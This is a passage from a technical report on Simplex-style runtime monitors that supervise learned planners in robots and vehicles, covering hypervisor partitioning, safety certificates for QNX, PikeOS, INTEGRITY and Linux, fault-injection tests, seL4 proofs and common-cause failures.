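Some communication software avoids copying data to save time. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software project for cars, requires "zero-copy" communication, which makes sense for large camera images. A motor command is only a few bytes long, so copying it takes almost no time.

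S-CORE also has two ASIL B requirements for data that several programs receive. A less critical receiver must not be able to duplicate data for a more critical one, or drop it before the more critical one has read it. Without the rule against dropping data, a planner that marked a laser scan as finished could make the monitor miss it.

### The Simplex architecture

When the monitor rejects a command, something else has to control the machine. The *Simplex architecture* handles this with three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a safe controller that is simple and verified, and a decision module that switches between them. In this report, the learned planner is the high-performance controller, and the safety monitor includes the decision module and the safe controller.

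*S3A* (2012) reports uses of the Simplex architecture in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. Developers can also upgrade the complex controller safely, which is useful if that controller is a planner they keep retraining. A later version of Simplex, System-Level Simplex, moved the decision module and the safe controller to separate hardware.

The safe controller can do less than the planner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can affect the machine only while the run-time checks allow it. For the warehouse robot, the safe controller may only need to apply the brakes.

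The hard part is deciding when to switch. The safe controller may be unable to recover if the decision module waits too long, but the planner is rarely used if the module switches too early. The rule therefore depends on what the safe controller can still recover from, not on how good the planner is.

### The Nesti study: a pendulum

Nesti and colleagues tested the whole arrangement on real machines. They ran neural controllers in one virtual machine and a monitor in another on the same AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip. A type 1 hypervisor called CLARE separated the two virtual machines. Three of the seven researchers are affiliated with Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

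The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at its end. Linux and a neural network with 769 parameters ran on three cores. The monitor and the safe controller ran on the fourth core under Erika3, a real-time operating system. Linux could not access the sensors or the motor. The safety partition measured the angles, sent them to the network and read the command it returned.

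The monitor needs to know whether the safe controller could still bring the pole upright. Let **x** be a list of four numbers: the angles of the arm and pole, measured from the balanced position, and the speeds at which they are changing. The states from which the safe controller can recover form its *region of attraction*. Nobody can calculate this region exactly for such a machine, so the researchers fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside an estimate of it. A state lies inside the ellipsoid if

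**x**ᵀ*P***x** < 1

where *P* is a 4 × 4 matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left side is a single number that is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the ellipsoid's edge.

The monitor hands control to the safe controller if the number reaches 1, and returns it to the network only when the number falls below 0.1. Because the number grows with the square of the distance from balance, 0.1 is about 32% of the way from the centre to the edge. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the monitor from switching rapidly between the controller and the network.

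The monitor runs every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. Calculating the stability number took at most 0.4 microseconds. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again.

The round trip from the safety partition to the neural network and back took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds in 10,000 measurements. The longest left only 24 microseconds of the 4 ms period. At one measurement per period, 10,000 measurements cover 40 seconds. No reply in that sample was late, but if late replies occur independently, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about one every 13 seconds.

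This thin margin is less of a concern because the monitor also checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can switch to the safe controller if Linux is late. A slow network therefore reduces performance rather than safety. Safety does depend on the monitor itself running on time. The study describes CLARE's controls on caches and memory traffic but reports no test of the monitor's timing under a heavy competing load.

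### The missing prediction

The monitor tested the pendulum's present state. To guarantee stability, it should have tested the state predicted one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the safe controller cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited and because their ellipsoid was much smaller than the actual region from which the controller can recover. They did not see the problem in their experiments.

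They also looked for errors in the ellipsoid itself by sampling its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no unrecoverable state, but acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee that none exists.

The same gap could matter for the warehouse robot. At a constant 1.5 m/s, it needs 0.78 m to stop, including the distance it travels in the 20 ms before the monitor triggers the brakes. If a person is 0.8 m away, a check based only on the robot's present state passes. But if the planner accelerates the robot at 3 m/s² during those 20 ms, it needs 0.84 m and hits the person. The monitor therefore has to include the effect of the planner's command when it calculates the stopping distance.

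*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a switch that calculates the set of positions an autonomous vehicle could reach. If that set overlaps with an obstacle or with another vehicle's possible positions, the safe controller takes over.

The time needed for more elaborate decisions can vary widely. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for mobile robots that works out safe regions while the robot is running. Its decision module took 0.028 ms on average but 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case was less than 10% of their control period but longer than the pendulum's 4 ms cycle. On the warehouse robot, adding 4.13 ms to the monitor's 4 ms would leave less than 2 ms for delays from shared memory.

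### The Nesti study: a rover

The second machine was a small wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. The safety partition owned the laser scanner and the motor connection, while the AI partition owned the camera and the wireless link. The safety partition reduced each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side, and the neural network used them to choose a speed and a turning rate. All tasks ran every 100 ms, as often as scans arrived.

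It is hard to write equations for everything that can go wrong in a corridor, so the monitor used three zones based on the measured distances:

| Zone | What the safe controller does |
|---|---|
| Z1, the farthest from an obstacle | Limits speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Z2 | Limits speed to 1 m/s |
| Z3, the nearest | Stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop |

The researchers first commanded the rover to drive towards a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed and stopped the rover before it hit the wall. In normal driving, the network could command at most 1 m/s, so only Z3 could have any effect.

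In the sudden-obstacle test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms period. At 1 m/s, the rover travels 10 cm in that time before it begins to brake.

In the simulated attack, an outside user sent the AI partition a message that doubled the network's output, raising the maximum speed to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls. The monitor limited the rover's speed in Z1 and briefly in Z2, and the rover finished the course without a collision or a safety stop. This is direct evidence that a monitor can contain bad commands without identifying their cause.

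The simulated attacker changed a number inside the AI partition and did not try to break through the hypervisor, so the result is not evidence that the partitions would withstand an attack. The researchers say this change may not count as a proper cyberattack. The speed of 2 m/s was also well below the 3 m/s at which they had tested the forward zones.

A monitor can also depend on the planner through an assumption in its design, even if it checks every message. The researchers kept the side zones small because wider ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They justified this partly by saying that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. That limit was part of the untrusted software, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover still avoided the walls, but the argument for the side zones no longer held.

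The rover's safety partition also ran ordinary Linux, with no internet access and few services. Using Linux meant the partition could run existing drivers and ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. But Linux is very hard to certify, so the pendulum's real-time operating system is the better model for a product.

Both neural networks were small enough to run on the processor's cores without a graphics processor or other accelerator, so the study does not cover the memory traffic of a graphics processor. The study supports the design of the monitor and its communication much more strongly than the claim that the two partitions cannot disturb each other.

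### Which devices the safety partition must own

The two machines suggest that the safety partition needs to be assigned every sensor its decision depends on, and that it needs to control the last step before the motors and brakes. On the rover, every command to the motors had to pass through the safety partition.

A designer could instead let the planner operate the motors and give the monitor only an emergency brake. This would be simpler, but the monitor could only stop the robot, not reduce a dangerous speed to a safe one as it did in Z1 and Z2. The planner could also keep driving the motors against the brake unless the monitor could cut power to the motors.

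For the warehouse robot, the safety partition should own the laser scanner, the wheel sensors, the motor interface and the brakes. The AI partition can have the cameras and the wireless connection. A heavy load lengthens the stopping distance, so if only the planner knows what the robot is carrying, the monitor should assume the heaviest permitted load. If the monitor enforces a lower speed in certain aisles, it needs a position that does not come from the planner.

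The available connectors may make it awkward to divide devices between the partitions. Nesti and colleagues had to give each partition one of two network ports and one of two USB ports. They sized the partitions over several rounds of design, and the rover's safety partition ended up using two cores. A robot's builder should therefore decide which partition gets each device before choosing a board.

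### When the monitor relies on the planner's perception

A laser scanner and a distance threshold may be enough in a corridor, but a car's monitor has to detect obstacles much farther away. The planner already has neural networks that recognize people and vehicles, but if the monitor relies on their results too, a pedestrian they miss will be missing from the input to both. The monitor will then not intervene when the planner keeps driving.

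Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, avoid this by giving the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 m, the guarantee covers an obstacle 0.3 m high up to 10 m away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s can stop within 10 m only if its speed is at most about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. Independent perception gives the monitor a sound basis for its decisions, but it can force the vehicle to drive slowly.

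The safety layer in that design also has only one response, a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing such losses by letting the two layers exchange more information. Lui Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture, is a co-author.

When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer reports which limits the action breaks and requests another proposal. If that is also unsafe, the safety layer uses its own safe action. The final action provably always satisfies the safety constraints if the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the safety software is operating under the conditions it was designed for. The proof works because every final action has either passed the check or come from the safety layer. It does not cover how long the planner takes to reply, so a real monitor would also need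 a deadline for the second proposal.

Passing information in the other direction is more controversial. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning output. They argue for exceptions under stated conditions and give lane detection as an example. They classify it as independent of obstacle detection because neither function uses the other's output, so a fault in one does not spread to the other through the data flow.

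This independence is narrower than what ISO 26262 requires. Both functions may use the same camera images, so glare could mislead both. On a shared chip they would probably also run in the same AI partition, where one software fault could affect both. If the monitor ignores objects outside the lane and the lane boundary is wrong, it may ignore a person in the vehicle's path, whereas a monitor that treated every object ahead as an obstacle would brake.

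The warehouse robot's designer could make more limited use of the planner's perception, letting it trigger braking but never prevent it. If the planner reports a person whom the laser scanner cannot see, perhaps behind a glass door, the monitor brakes. If the planner reports that the way is clear, the monitor ignores the report and relies on its own scan. A false report of a person then causes an unnecessary stop, and if the planner misses a person, the monitor works as it would without the planner. This works because stopping is safe for a slow warehouse robot. In a car on a motorway, sudden braking can cause a crash, so the monitor would have to check the planner's warning before braking.

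## What a certificate for the partitioning layer covers

Premise 4 is that the partitioning layer is correct and that the integrator has configured it correctly. Suppliers support the claim that the layer is correct with certificates from independent assessors. They can do much less to support the claim about configuration, because the assessor of a hypervisor never sees the robot that will use it.

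### Certifying a component before its use is known

A hypervisor maker sells the same product for cars, surgical robots and warehouse trucks, so it cannot know every customer's safety requirements in advance. ISO 26262 therefore allows a component to be developed as a *safety element out of context*, or SEooC. The supplier assumes what the future system will require and develops the component to meet those requirements. The integrator must then confirm that the assumptions hold in the actual machine. *Certify the Uncertified* explains that if an assumption does not hold, the integrator has to analyse the impact. IEC 61508 calls such a component a *compliant item* and requires the supplier to provide a safety manual.

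These certificates come with conditions. TÜV Rheinland (2015) certified QNX OS for Safety, the operating system beneath QNX's safety hypervisor, for safety goals up to ASIL D and applications up to SIL 3. The certificate applied only to versions on a separate revision list and to products identical to the one tested, and users had to follow the safety manual. It was due to expire in August 2020, or earlier if the underlying standards changed. ISO published a new edition of one of them, ISO 26262, in 2018. If today's certificates have the same clause, suppliers will have to renew them when the third edition of IEC 61508 appears.

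TÜV Rheinland rated the software SC 3 (*systematic capability* 3), meaning its development was rigorous enough for use in a SIL 3 function, provided the integrator follows the safety manual.

A buyer also needs the assessor's full report. The report is a mandatory part of TÜV SÜD's certificate for VxWorks 7, a real-time operating system from Wind River (2022), and the product complies with the standards only together with the report's current version.

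### What the integrator has to do

The conditions in a safety manual are called *assumptions of use*. Suppliers often give the manual only to customers, so the examples here are illustrative.

| Assumption of use | What the warehouse robot's builder must do |
|---|---|
| The product runs on a listed processor, in a listed version | Check both against the revision list after every update |
| An SMMU restricts every device that can write to memory | Find all such devices and test that the SMMU blocks them |
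| Safety software calls only approved functions | Check the monitor's code and the libraries it uses |
| The integrator bounds delays from shared hardware | Limit the planner's memory traffic and measure the monitor's timing |
| The system reacts safely to errors that the hypervisor reports | Connect those reports to the brakes |

The fourth row matters most for a learned planner. If the supplier leaves memory contention to the integrator, the hypervisor's certificate can be valid even on a chip where the planner makes the monitor miss its deadlines.

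QNX sells two hypervisors with similar names. According to QNX (2026), the ordinary QNX Hypervisor 8.0.4 has no safety certification, and customers must not use it in a safety-related production system. Those systems need QNX Hypervisor for Safety, which customers may use only as its safety manual specifies. A robot maker who builds a prototype on the ordinary version must therefore switch to the safety version before production.

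### Why a certified kernel does not make a certified machine

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor that detects a person to the brake that stops the robot. Suppose the dangerous failure rates of the warehouse robot's parts, which are invented, are 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the laser scanner, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the chip and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the brake circuit. If the failure of any one of them defeats the function, the total is

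(4 + 5 + 3) × 10⁻⁷ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This figure is in the SIL 1 range, even if the hypervisor is certified for use up to SIL 3, and a better hypervisor would not change it.

The certificate also does not cover the monitor's own code, its stopping-distance formula or the choice of sensors. QNX tells customers that they are fully responsible for a device's behaviour, even when they use other companies' components. QNX has IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 certificates for its safety hypervisor but lists it as only "certifiable" under IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1, the machinery standards that matter most for a warehouse robot. The existing certificates should make an assessment under those standards easier, but the robot's builder still has to complete one.

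Some advertising is unclear about this limit. Texas Instruments' *GHS-3P-INTEGRITY-RTOS* describes the INTEGRITY kernel as providing "certified freedom-from-interference". An assessor can certify that a kernel has mechanisms for separating programs, but whether one program can make another violate a safety requirement also depends on the requirement, the chip and the configuration. The kernel's assessor cannot know any of these in full.

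### The QNX, PikeOS and INTEGRITY certificates

The three leading suppliers advertise similar levels, but the products and versions behind them differ.

| Product | Highest level under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| QNX OS for Safety 8.0 | SIL 3, ASIL D | Operating system, certified as an SEooC |
| QNX Hypervisor for Safety 8.0 | SIL 3, ASIL D | Extends the certification to the hypervisor |
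| PikeOS 5.1.3 | SIL 3, ASIL D | IEC 61508 certificate covers hardware virtualization on ARMv8 |
| PikeOS 4.2.3 | SIL 2, ASIL B | Three processor architectures |
| INTEGRITY, version not stated | SIL 3, ASIL C or D | Kernel; sources differ on the ASIL |

QNX released the current operating system in August 2025, and Autosphere's *QNX Launches QNX OS for Safety (QOS) 8.0* (2025) describes it as a certified SEooC. QNX lists the same levels for the hypervisor. TÜV Rheinland had already certified an earlier version of the hypervisor to those levels, according to BlackBerry QNX's *TüV Rheinland Certifies the QNX ® Hypervisor 2.0 for Safety*.

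PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, combines a real-time operating system and a hypervisor. SYSGO's *New Safety Certifications for PikeOS 5.1.3* reports that TÜV SÜD's certificates include hardware virtualization, which PikeOS needs to run Linux as a guest on ARMv8 processors. The certificates therefore cover the code that would confine a planner. The POSIX extension, which supports programs written for Unix-like systems, reached only SIL 2, so a monitor that depends on it cannot use the kernel's SIL 3 rating.

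SYSGO's *Safety Certification* lists ASIL D for the same version but refers specifically to Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development, not the chip underneath. SYSGO announced that the earlier PikeOS 4.2.3 had reached only SIL 2 and ASIL B. A builder who keeps an older version for compatibility therefore can't rely on the newer certificate.

Green Hills Software's *Green Hills Platform for Industrial Safety* names TÜV NORD and exida as the assessors who certified the INTEGRITY kernel to SIL 3. For automotive use, exida's *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY RTOS* lists ASIL C, while Green Hills Software advertises ASIL D. exida's listing names no version, so it may describe an older one, or another assessor may have issued the higher rating. A customer needs to see the certificate for the version on offer. Green Hills also sells INTEGRITY-178, a separate product for aircraft, whose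 aviation and security certificates do not cover the industrial kernel.

In May 2026 Green Hills Software announced software for AMD's Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, a chip that combines AI processing with cores for safety functions. The company gives INTEGRITY's safety level as ASIL D and SIL 3/4 but gives none for Multivisor, which lets INTEGRITY host Linux. The separation could still be sound if Multivisor lacks the privileges to disturb the safety monitor, which an integrator would have to confirm from the safety manual.

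### When another company supplies the hypervisor

A certificate can cover the software on one side of a boundary but not the boundary itself, as on Nvidia's IGX Thor. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* describes this robot computer, which runs QNX OS for Safety 8.0 beside AI software. QNX supplies the certified operating system in the safety partition, while Nvidia supplies the hypervisor that separates this partition from the AI.

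QNX describes its operating system "along with" IGX Thor as pre-certified up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. Later on the same page, it attributes the certification evidence specifically to QNX OS for Safety 8.0. That evidence supports the claim that the monitor's operating system works correctly. Premise 4 needs separate evidence for Nvidia's hypervisor, including a certificate or safety case for the exact version and the hypervisor's own assumptions of use.

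QNX also advertises "isolation by design, not configuration", referring to its microkernel, which runs drivers and other services as separate programs outside the kernel. This design protects programs inside the QNX partition from one another, but a memory-map error in Nvidia's hypervisor could still expose all of them to the planner.

A second claim is that QNX's response times hold under any system load. An operating system can bound how long its own scheduler takes, but not the delays that another partition's memory traffic causes.

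### Safety-certified Linux

Some suppliers want to run safety software on Linux itself. Red Hat says its In-Vehicle Operating System can run ASIL B applications alongside QM software on one chip under one operating system. It bases the claim on evidence, developed with exida, of freedom from interference across the operating system's layers.

In January, exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) reported that the mixed-criticality subsystems had received a certificate, as a step towards ASIL B for the whole system. In a later announcement from Red Hat, exida called this a "concept certificate" and said that Red Hat had since obtained a further certification.

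According to Black's *Freedom from interference in a shared SoC with Linux* (2025), Red Hat supports several ways of separating programs but prefers containers. A *container* gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network connections, and Linux can limit its share of memory and processor time. As Cinque and colleagues explain, a container does not imitate a separate machine. All containers use the same kernel, so that kernel has to prevent the planner from interfering with the monitor.

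Elektrobit, a German maker of automotive software, takes a different approach with EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, which it offers for uses up to ASIL B and SIL 2. A hypervisor beneath Linux supervises how the kernel treats the safety programs, so the safety argument depends mainly on the hypervisor and the supervision software, and much less on all of Linux being correct.

Relying on the Linux kernel has advantages. It runs on a vast number of machines, many developers review it, and it already has drivers for the sensors and processors that robots use. Programs under one kernel can also exchange data without passing it between virtual machines. exida's work with Red Hat is evidence that an experienced assessor considers at least some safety uses of Linux defensible.

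The main objection is the amount of privileged code. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one product compiles only part of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot's kernel contains 2 million lines and that one serious error remains per 10,000 lines. The kernel would have 200 such errors, while a hypervisor the size of Bao, about 8,400 lines, would have about one. Most of the 200 might never affect the monitor, but an assessor would need grounds for believing that. The planner also makes heavy use of the graphics driver, one of the larger and more complicated parts of the kernel.

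Under the coexistence rule, software that separates partitions must meet the highest ASIL among them. An ASIL B Linux could therefore protect an ASIL B monitor, but not an ASIL D one. exida (2025) assessed a Linux system from the British company Codethink for a higher target, SIL 3, against parts of IEC 61508. SYSGO describes SIL 3 as the highest level under that standard for software alone.

The warehouse robot does not need certified Linux because its monitor runs on a small real-time operating system. Certified Linux makes more sense for safety functions, such as camera-based obstacle detection, that depend on large Linux libraries.

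### Evidence from the development process

These certificates mostly provide evidence about the development process. Assessors check how the supplier specified, reviewed and tested the code, and whether they can trace each requirement to a test. This makes serious errors less likely, but nobody can use it to calculate how many remain.

Open-source hypervisors often lack this evidence, whatever the quality of their code. *Certify the Uncertified* found no public documents describing how Jailhouse's developers planned or designed it. Anyone who wanted to certify it would have to write those documents from scratch.

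A *safety case* combines process evidence and other evidence in one argument that links each claim to its support. Larrucea Ortube built modular safety cases under IEC 61508 for a generic hypervisor, a partition, a multi-core chip and a network. Larrucea Ortube also compared the generic requirements with actual products, including the XtratuM hypervisor and the Zynq-7000 chip, and used a wind turbine as the case study.

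The modular form suits robots because a builder can replace the chip without rewriting the whole argument for the hypervisor. It also shows what the hypervisor needs from other parts. The requirements for the Zynq-7000 include spatial and temporal independence, exclusive access to peripherals, correct configuration and a defined reaction to errors. A certification body assessed the safety cases, which is good evidence that the method can satisfy an assessor. But Larrucea Ortube says that assessing temporal independence is a challenge that significantly increases the cost of engineering and certification.

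### Testing and fault injection

Testers can attack the separation directly by making one partition try to read and write forbidden addresses, sending the hypervisor malformed requests, or corrupting the hypervisor's data (*fault injection*).

*Certify the Uncertified* tested the Jailhouse hypervisor with fault injection. The researchers ran Linux on one core of a two-core board and FreeRTOS, a real-time operating system, on the other. To imitate brief hardware faults, such as those caused by radiation, they flipped random bits in the processor's registers while the hypervisor was handling traps and requests from its guests. The medium-intensity tests flipped a bit in one register every 100 calls, and the high-intensity tests corrupted several registers every 50 calls. Each test lasted one minute.

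Jailhouse handled some of the faults well. When the researchers disturbed calls from the Linux side at high intensity, Jailhouse rejected the invalid arguments and did not create the new partition. In a few medium-intensity tests, the FreeRTOS partition stopped but Linux kept running, so the hypervisor had contained the fault.

However, the whole system crashed in 30% of the medium-intensity tests on traps from the FreeRTOS core. On a robot, such a crash would stop both the planner and the monitor. Since one test could include many bit flips, the chance that a single flip crashes the system may be much lower than 30%.

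At high intensity, Jailhouse sometimes created the FreeRTOS partition and reported it as running although it did nothing. A robot that releases its brakes because the hypervisor lists the safety partition as "running" could drive off without a working monitor. The brakes should stay on until the monitor sends a signal that it produces only after processing a fresh laser scan.

These tests examined how one old version of Jailhouse on one board handles hardware faults. They did not test whether a faulty planner can break out of its partition. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* proposes a more systematic way to test isolation, because existing tools each cover only some isolation mechanisms and do not show which certification requirements their tests support. It identifies eight mechanisms, such as memory access control, fixed memory quotas and cyclic scheduling,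 and links them to requirements in a security standard and to suitable tests.

The framework would help an assessor find untested mechanisms, but none of the eight specifically limits traffic on the memory bus. A hypervisor could pass tests for all eight and still let a planner slow the monitor.

Even a perfect record has limited weight. If a team injects 10,000 independent faults and none breaches the separation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a breach per fault is about

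3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

This holds only for faults drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. An untested device or an unusual sequence of requests could be far more likely to cause a breach.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program instead of a sample. The best-known example for a kernel is seL4. Its developers completed the first proof in 2009, using a proof checker to show that about 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as a mathematical specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, no sequence of requests can crash the kernel or make it depart from the specification.

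Correct code could still follow a bad specification, so later work proved that the specification enforces separation. One proof covers *integrity*, meaning that, with a suitable configuration, a program can change only the data it has permission to change. This is close to Rushby's second equation, in which BLACK's view stays the same when RED acts. Another proof covers *confidentiality*, meaning that information does not reach a program without permission. For some processors, a further proof showed that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

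The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The processor behaves as the mathematical model describes.
- The start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct.
- The kernel manages caches and stored address translations properly.
- Devices with direct memory access cannot write where they should not.
- The initial configuration gives each program the intended permissions.

The separation proofs do not bound delays from shared memory, so they support premise 1 much more than premise 2. They also apply only to particular configurations. In 2023 they did not cover multi-core configurations, so they would not apply to a warehouse robot that runs one seL4 kernel across all its cores. The virtual machine software outside the kernel needs its own evidence.

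Few suppliers have to formally verify their partitioning layer. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties* noted in 2022 that formal verification makes certification costly and that standards require it only at high assurance levels. A certificate at a lower level can therefore be valid without a formal proof. seL4 has a formal proof, but that alone does not give a product a safety integrity level (SIL).

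### Can anyone claim non-interference?

Experienced safety engineers disagree about how much such evidence can establish. In an exchange on a system safety mailing list (*systemsafety Digest, Vol 55, Issue 11*), Pont (2017) wrote that he was sceptical whenever someone told him that one software component could not interfere with another on the same processor. He was sometimes less sceptical when told that the system could detect interference.

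Rod Chapman answered with SHOLIS, a 1996 British naval system for helicopter operations from ships. It ran SIL 4 software and less critical software in one program, with no operating system or memory protection. The team argued from analysis of the code that the two were separate. They used proof, traced information flow, calculated worst-case execution times and checked that input and output buffers could not overflow or run empty. Apart from about ten lines of assembly, they wrote everything in SPARK Ada, a language designed for such analysis.

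Pont accepted that this would increase his confidence in the system but remained sceptical of the claim about interference. Chapman (2017) replied in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 55, Issue 12* that, allowing for different definitions of "interfere", non-interference was exactly what the team had claimed. He added that the system had worked and gone into service.

Part of the disagreement was about that definition. Andy Ashworth argued that a SIL 4 process gives assurance that failures of less critical software will not compromise safety, but does not guarantee that this software has no effect on critical software. Pont largely agreed, but considered freedom from interference a rather stronger claim. In ISO 26262, though, the term has roughly Ashworth's weaker meaning, since it concerns only failures that violate a safety requirement.

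Chapman's example shows that a team can make a strong case without a hypervisor if it can analyse all the code. Nobody can do that for Linux and a learned planner. Martyn Thomas argued more generally in the same exchange that assessing everything every component might do is usually impractical, so the architecture has to protect the critical functions. With a hypervisor, detailed analysis can focus on a few thousand lines of code. Pont's preference for detection is still good advice, because a watchdog can catch a stalled monitor even when the analysis contains a mistake.

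### A configuration error with no kernel bug

The integrator can break the separation even when the hypervisor works as its developers intended. Suppose the warehouse robot's builder uses a QNX hypervisor and gives Linux direct control of the camera interface. A QNX service called smmuman sets the SMMU's limits for the camera.

If smmuman is not running, a virtual machine with such a device normally will not start. QNX's *DMA device containment* (version 7.1 documentation) describes one exception. If the addresses Linux uses are identical to the physical ones (*unity mapping*), the hypervisor reports the problem but starts Linux anyway. QNX warns customers not to use unity mapping in production.

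The failure could then develop as follows:

1. An engineer turns on unity mapping during early testing, so that the camera works before anyone has set up the SMMU. The setting stays in the final configuration.
2. The start-up script never launches smmuman. The hypervisor reports this, but nobody reads the message.
3. The team tests memory protection by making the planner's cores write to the monitor's memory. The hypervisor's page table blocks every attempt, and the tests pass.
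4. The camera driver reserves the last 1,843,200 bytes of the AI partition's memory, exactly enough for an image of 1280 × 720 pixels at 2 bytes each. The monitor's memory begins at the next address.
5. A later update switches the camera to 1920 × 1080 pixels, but the driver still reserves the old amount. Each image now takes 4,147,200 bytes, so the camera writes the last 2,304,000 bytes over the monitor's code and data.

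The driver's mistake is in Linux, and the safety argument allows for mistakes there. A working SMMU would have blocked the camera from accessing memory outside the AI partition. The hypervisor's certificate may still be valid, but the builder has broken a condition for relying on it, and premise 1 is false for this robot.

QNX's current documentation, for version 8.0, addresses the same risk by requiring smmuman for any guest-controlled device with direct memory access. Other platforms leave similar work to the integrator. Xilinx's *Versal and Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 SMMU Usage Guidance* gives steps for enabling the SMMU on AMD's chips. For some devices, the steps include changing registers to route the device's traffic through the part of the chip where the SMMU can check it.

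The builder could catch the error with a test that uses the device itself. Each time the robot starts, test software instructs the camera interface to write to an empty page outside the AI partition, and the monitor keeps the brakes on if the page changes. The monitor should also require the SMMU's record of a blocked access before it releases the brakes, because the page may be unchanged only because the camera interface never attempted the write.

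## Failures that strike both partitions at once

With the SMMU running and every setting correct, the warehouse robot's planner can no longer reach the monitor's memory. But both programs still run on the same chip, with the same power supply and clock. Premise 5 is that no single event disables both partitions. A hypervisor can do little to make this true, and both programs share the hypervisor too.

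According to *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), engineers should expect any complex chip, or the software in it, to fail if enough copies run for long enough. A backup does not protect against a failure if the same cause can disable it too. The article's example is two aircraft engines that share one fuel pump.

### What the partitions still share

| Shared resource | Fault that affects both partitions | What can reveal or contain it |
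|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage dip makes cores miscalculate or restart | A voltage monitor outside the chip |
| Clock | The clock stops, slows down or speeds up | A timer with its own clock |
| Temperature | Overheating slows the chip or shuts it down | A temperature sensor that triggers a stop |
| Memory controller and interconnect | Requests stall or return wrong data | Error-correcting codes, timeouts |
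| Boot chain | Start-up code loads the wrong software | Brakes that stay on until the monitor has processed a scan |
| Silicon | A defect, wear or radiation upsets a circuit that both use | Self-tests, duplicated circuits |
| Hypervisor | A crash stops every partition | A watchdog outside the chip |

Many of these faults stop both programs, and the brakes can then engage by themselves. It is more dangerous if both programs keep running with the same wrong information.

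Suppose the planner and the monitor both measure speed by counting wheel-sensor pulses over a fixed time, and the chip's clock starts to run 25% fast. Each count then covers only 80% of the intended time, so the speed readings are 20% too low. The planner speeds the robot up until its reading reaches 1.5 m/s, when the true speed is 1.5 / 0.8 ≈ 1.9 m/s. The monitor also reads 1.5 m/s and calculates a stopping distance of 0.78 m, but the true distance is about 1.2 m. The monitor still finishes every scan on time, and a watchdog that uses the same clock does not react.

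Texas Instruments warns of a related problem in a safety manual. One clock failure could affect both a processor and its internal watchdog, so the manual recommends particular clock sources. It also makes the system integrator responsible for analysing common-cause failures.

Sharing a chip can lower the overall failure rate, but one failure can then affect everything on the chip. In an example from Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018), two 500,000-transistor chips have a combined rate of 140 failures per billion hours, while a single chip with a million transistors has a rate of 80.

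### Dependent failure analysis

ISO 26262 requires developers to look for such faults through *dependent failure analysis*, a structured search for anything that could make supposedly separate elements fail together. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* sets out the requirements and includes an informative annex on identifying these failures. Part 11 (ISO, 2018) adds guidance for semiconductors.

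The method distinguishes the root cause, called the *initiator*, from the *coupling factor* that carries its effect to several elements. Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, in *Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs*, describe the main steps. For the warehouse robot's clock, they might look like this:

1. Identify the elements that must be independent, here the monitor and the planner.
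2. Find an initiator, such as a faulty oscillator.
3. Trace the coupling factor, which is the clock network that supplies both programs' cores.
4. Choose a safety measure, such as an external timer that stops the robot if the chip's clock drifts.
5. Verify the measure, for instance by speeding up the clock on a test bench.
6. Judge the remaining risk, and improve the measure if the risk is too high.

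Chonnad and colleagues recommend using both top-down and bottom-up analysis. A top-down analysis starts from the harm, such as the robot hitting a person, which keeps attention on dangerous outcomes. A bottom-up analysis starts from individual causes and can find some that nobody had connected with that harm.

Developers also use checklists such as Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, which lists shared operating systems, schedulers and configuration data. For designs that rely on different software in each element, it also lists shared development tools, staff, and social and cultural background. If the same engineer wrote the speed calculation for both the planner and the monitor, both could contain the same mistake in units, even on separate processors.

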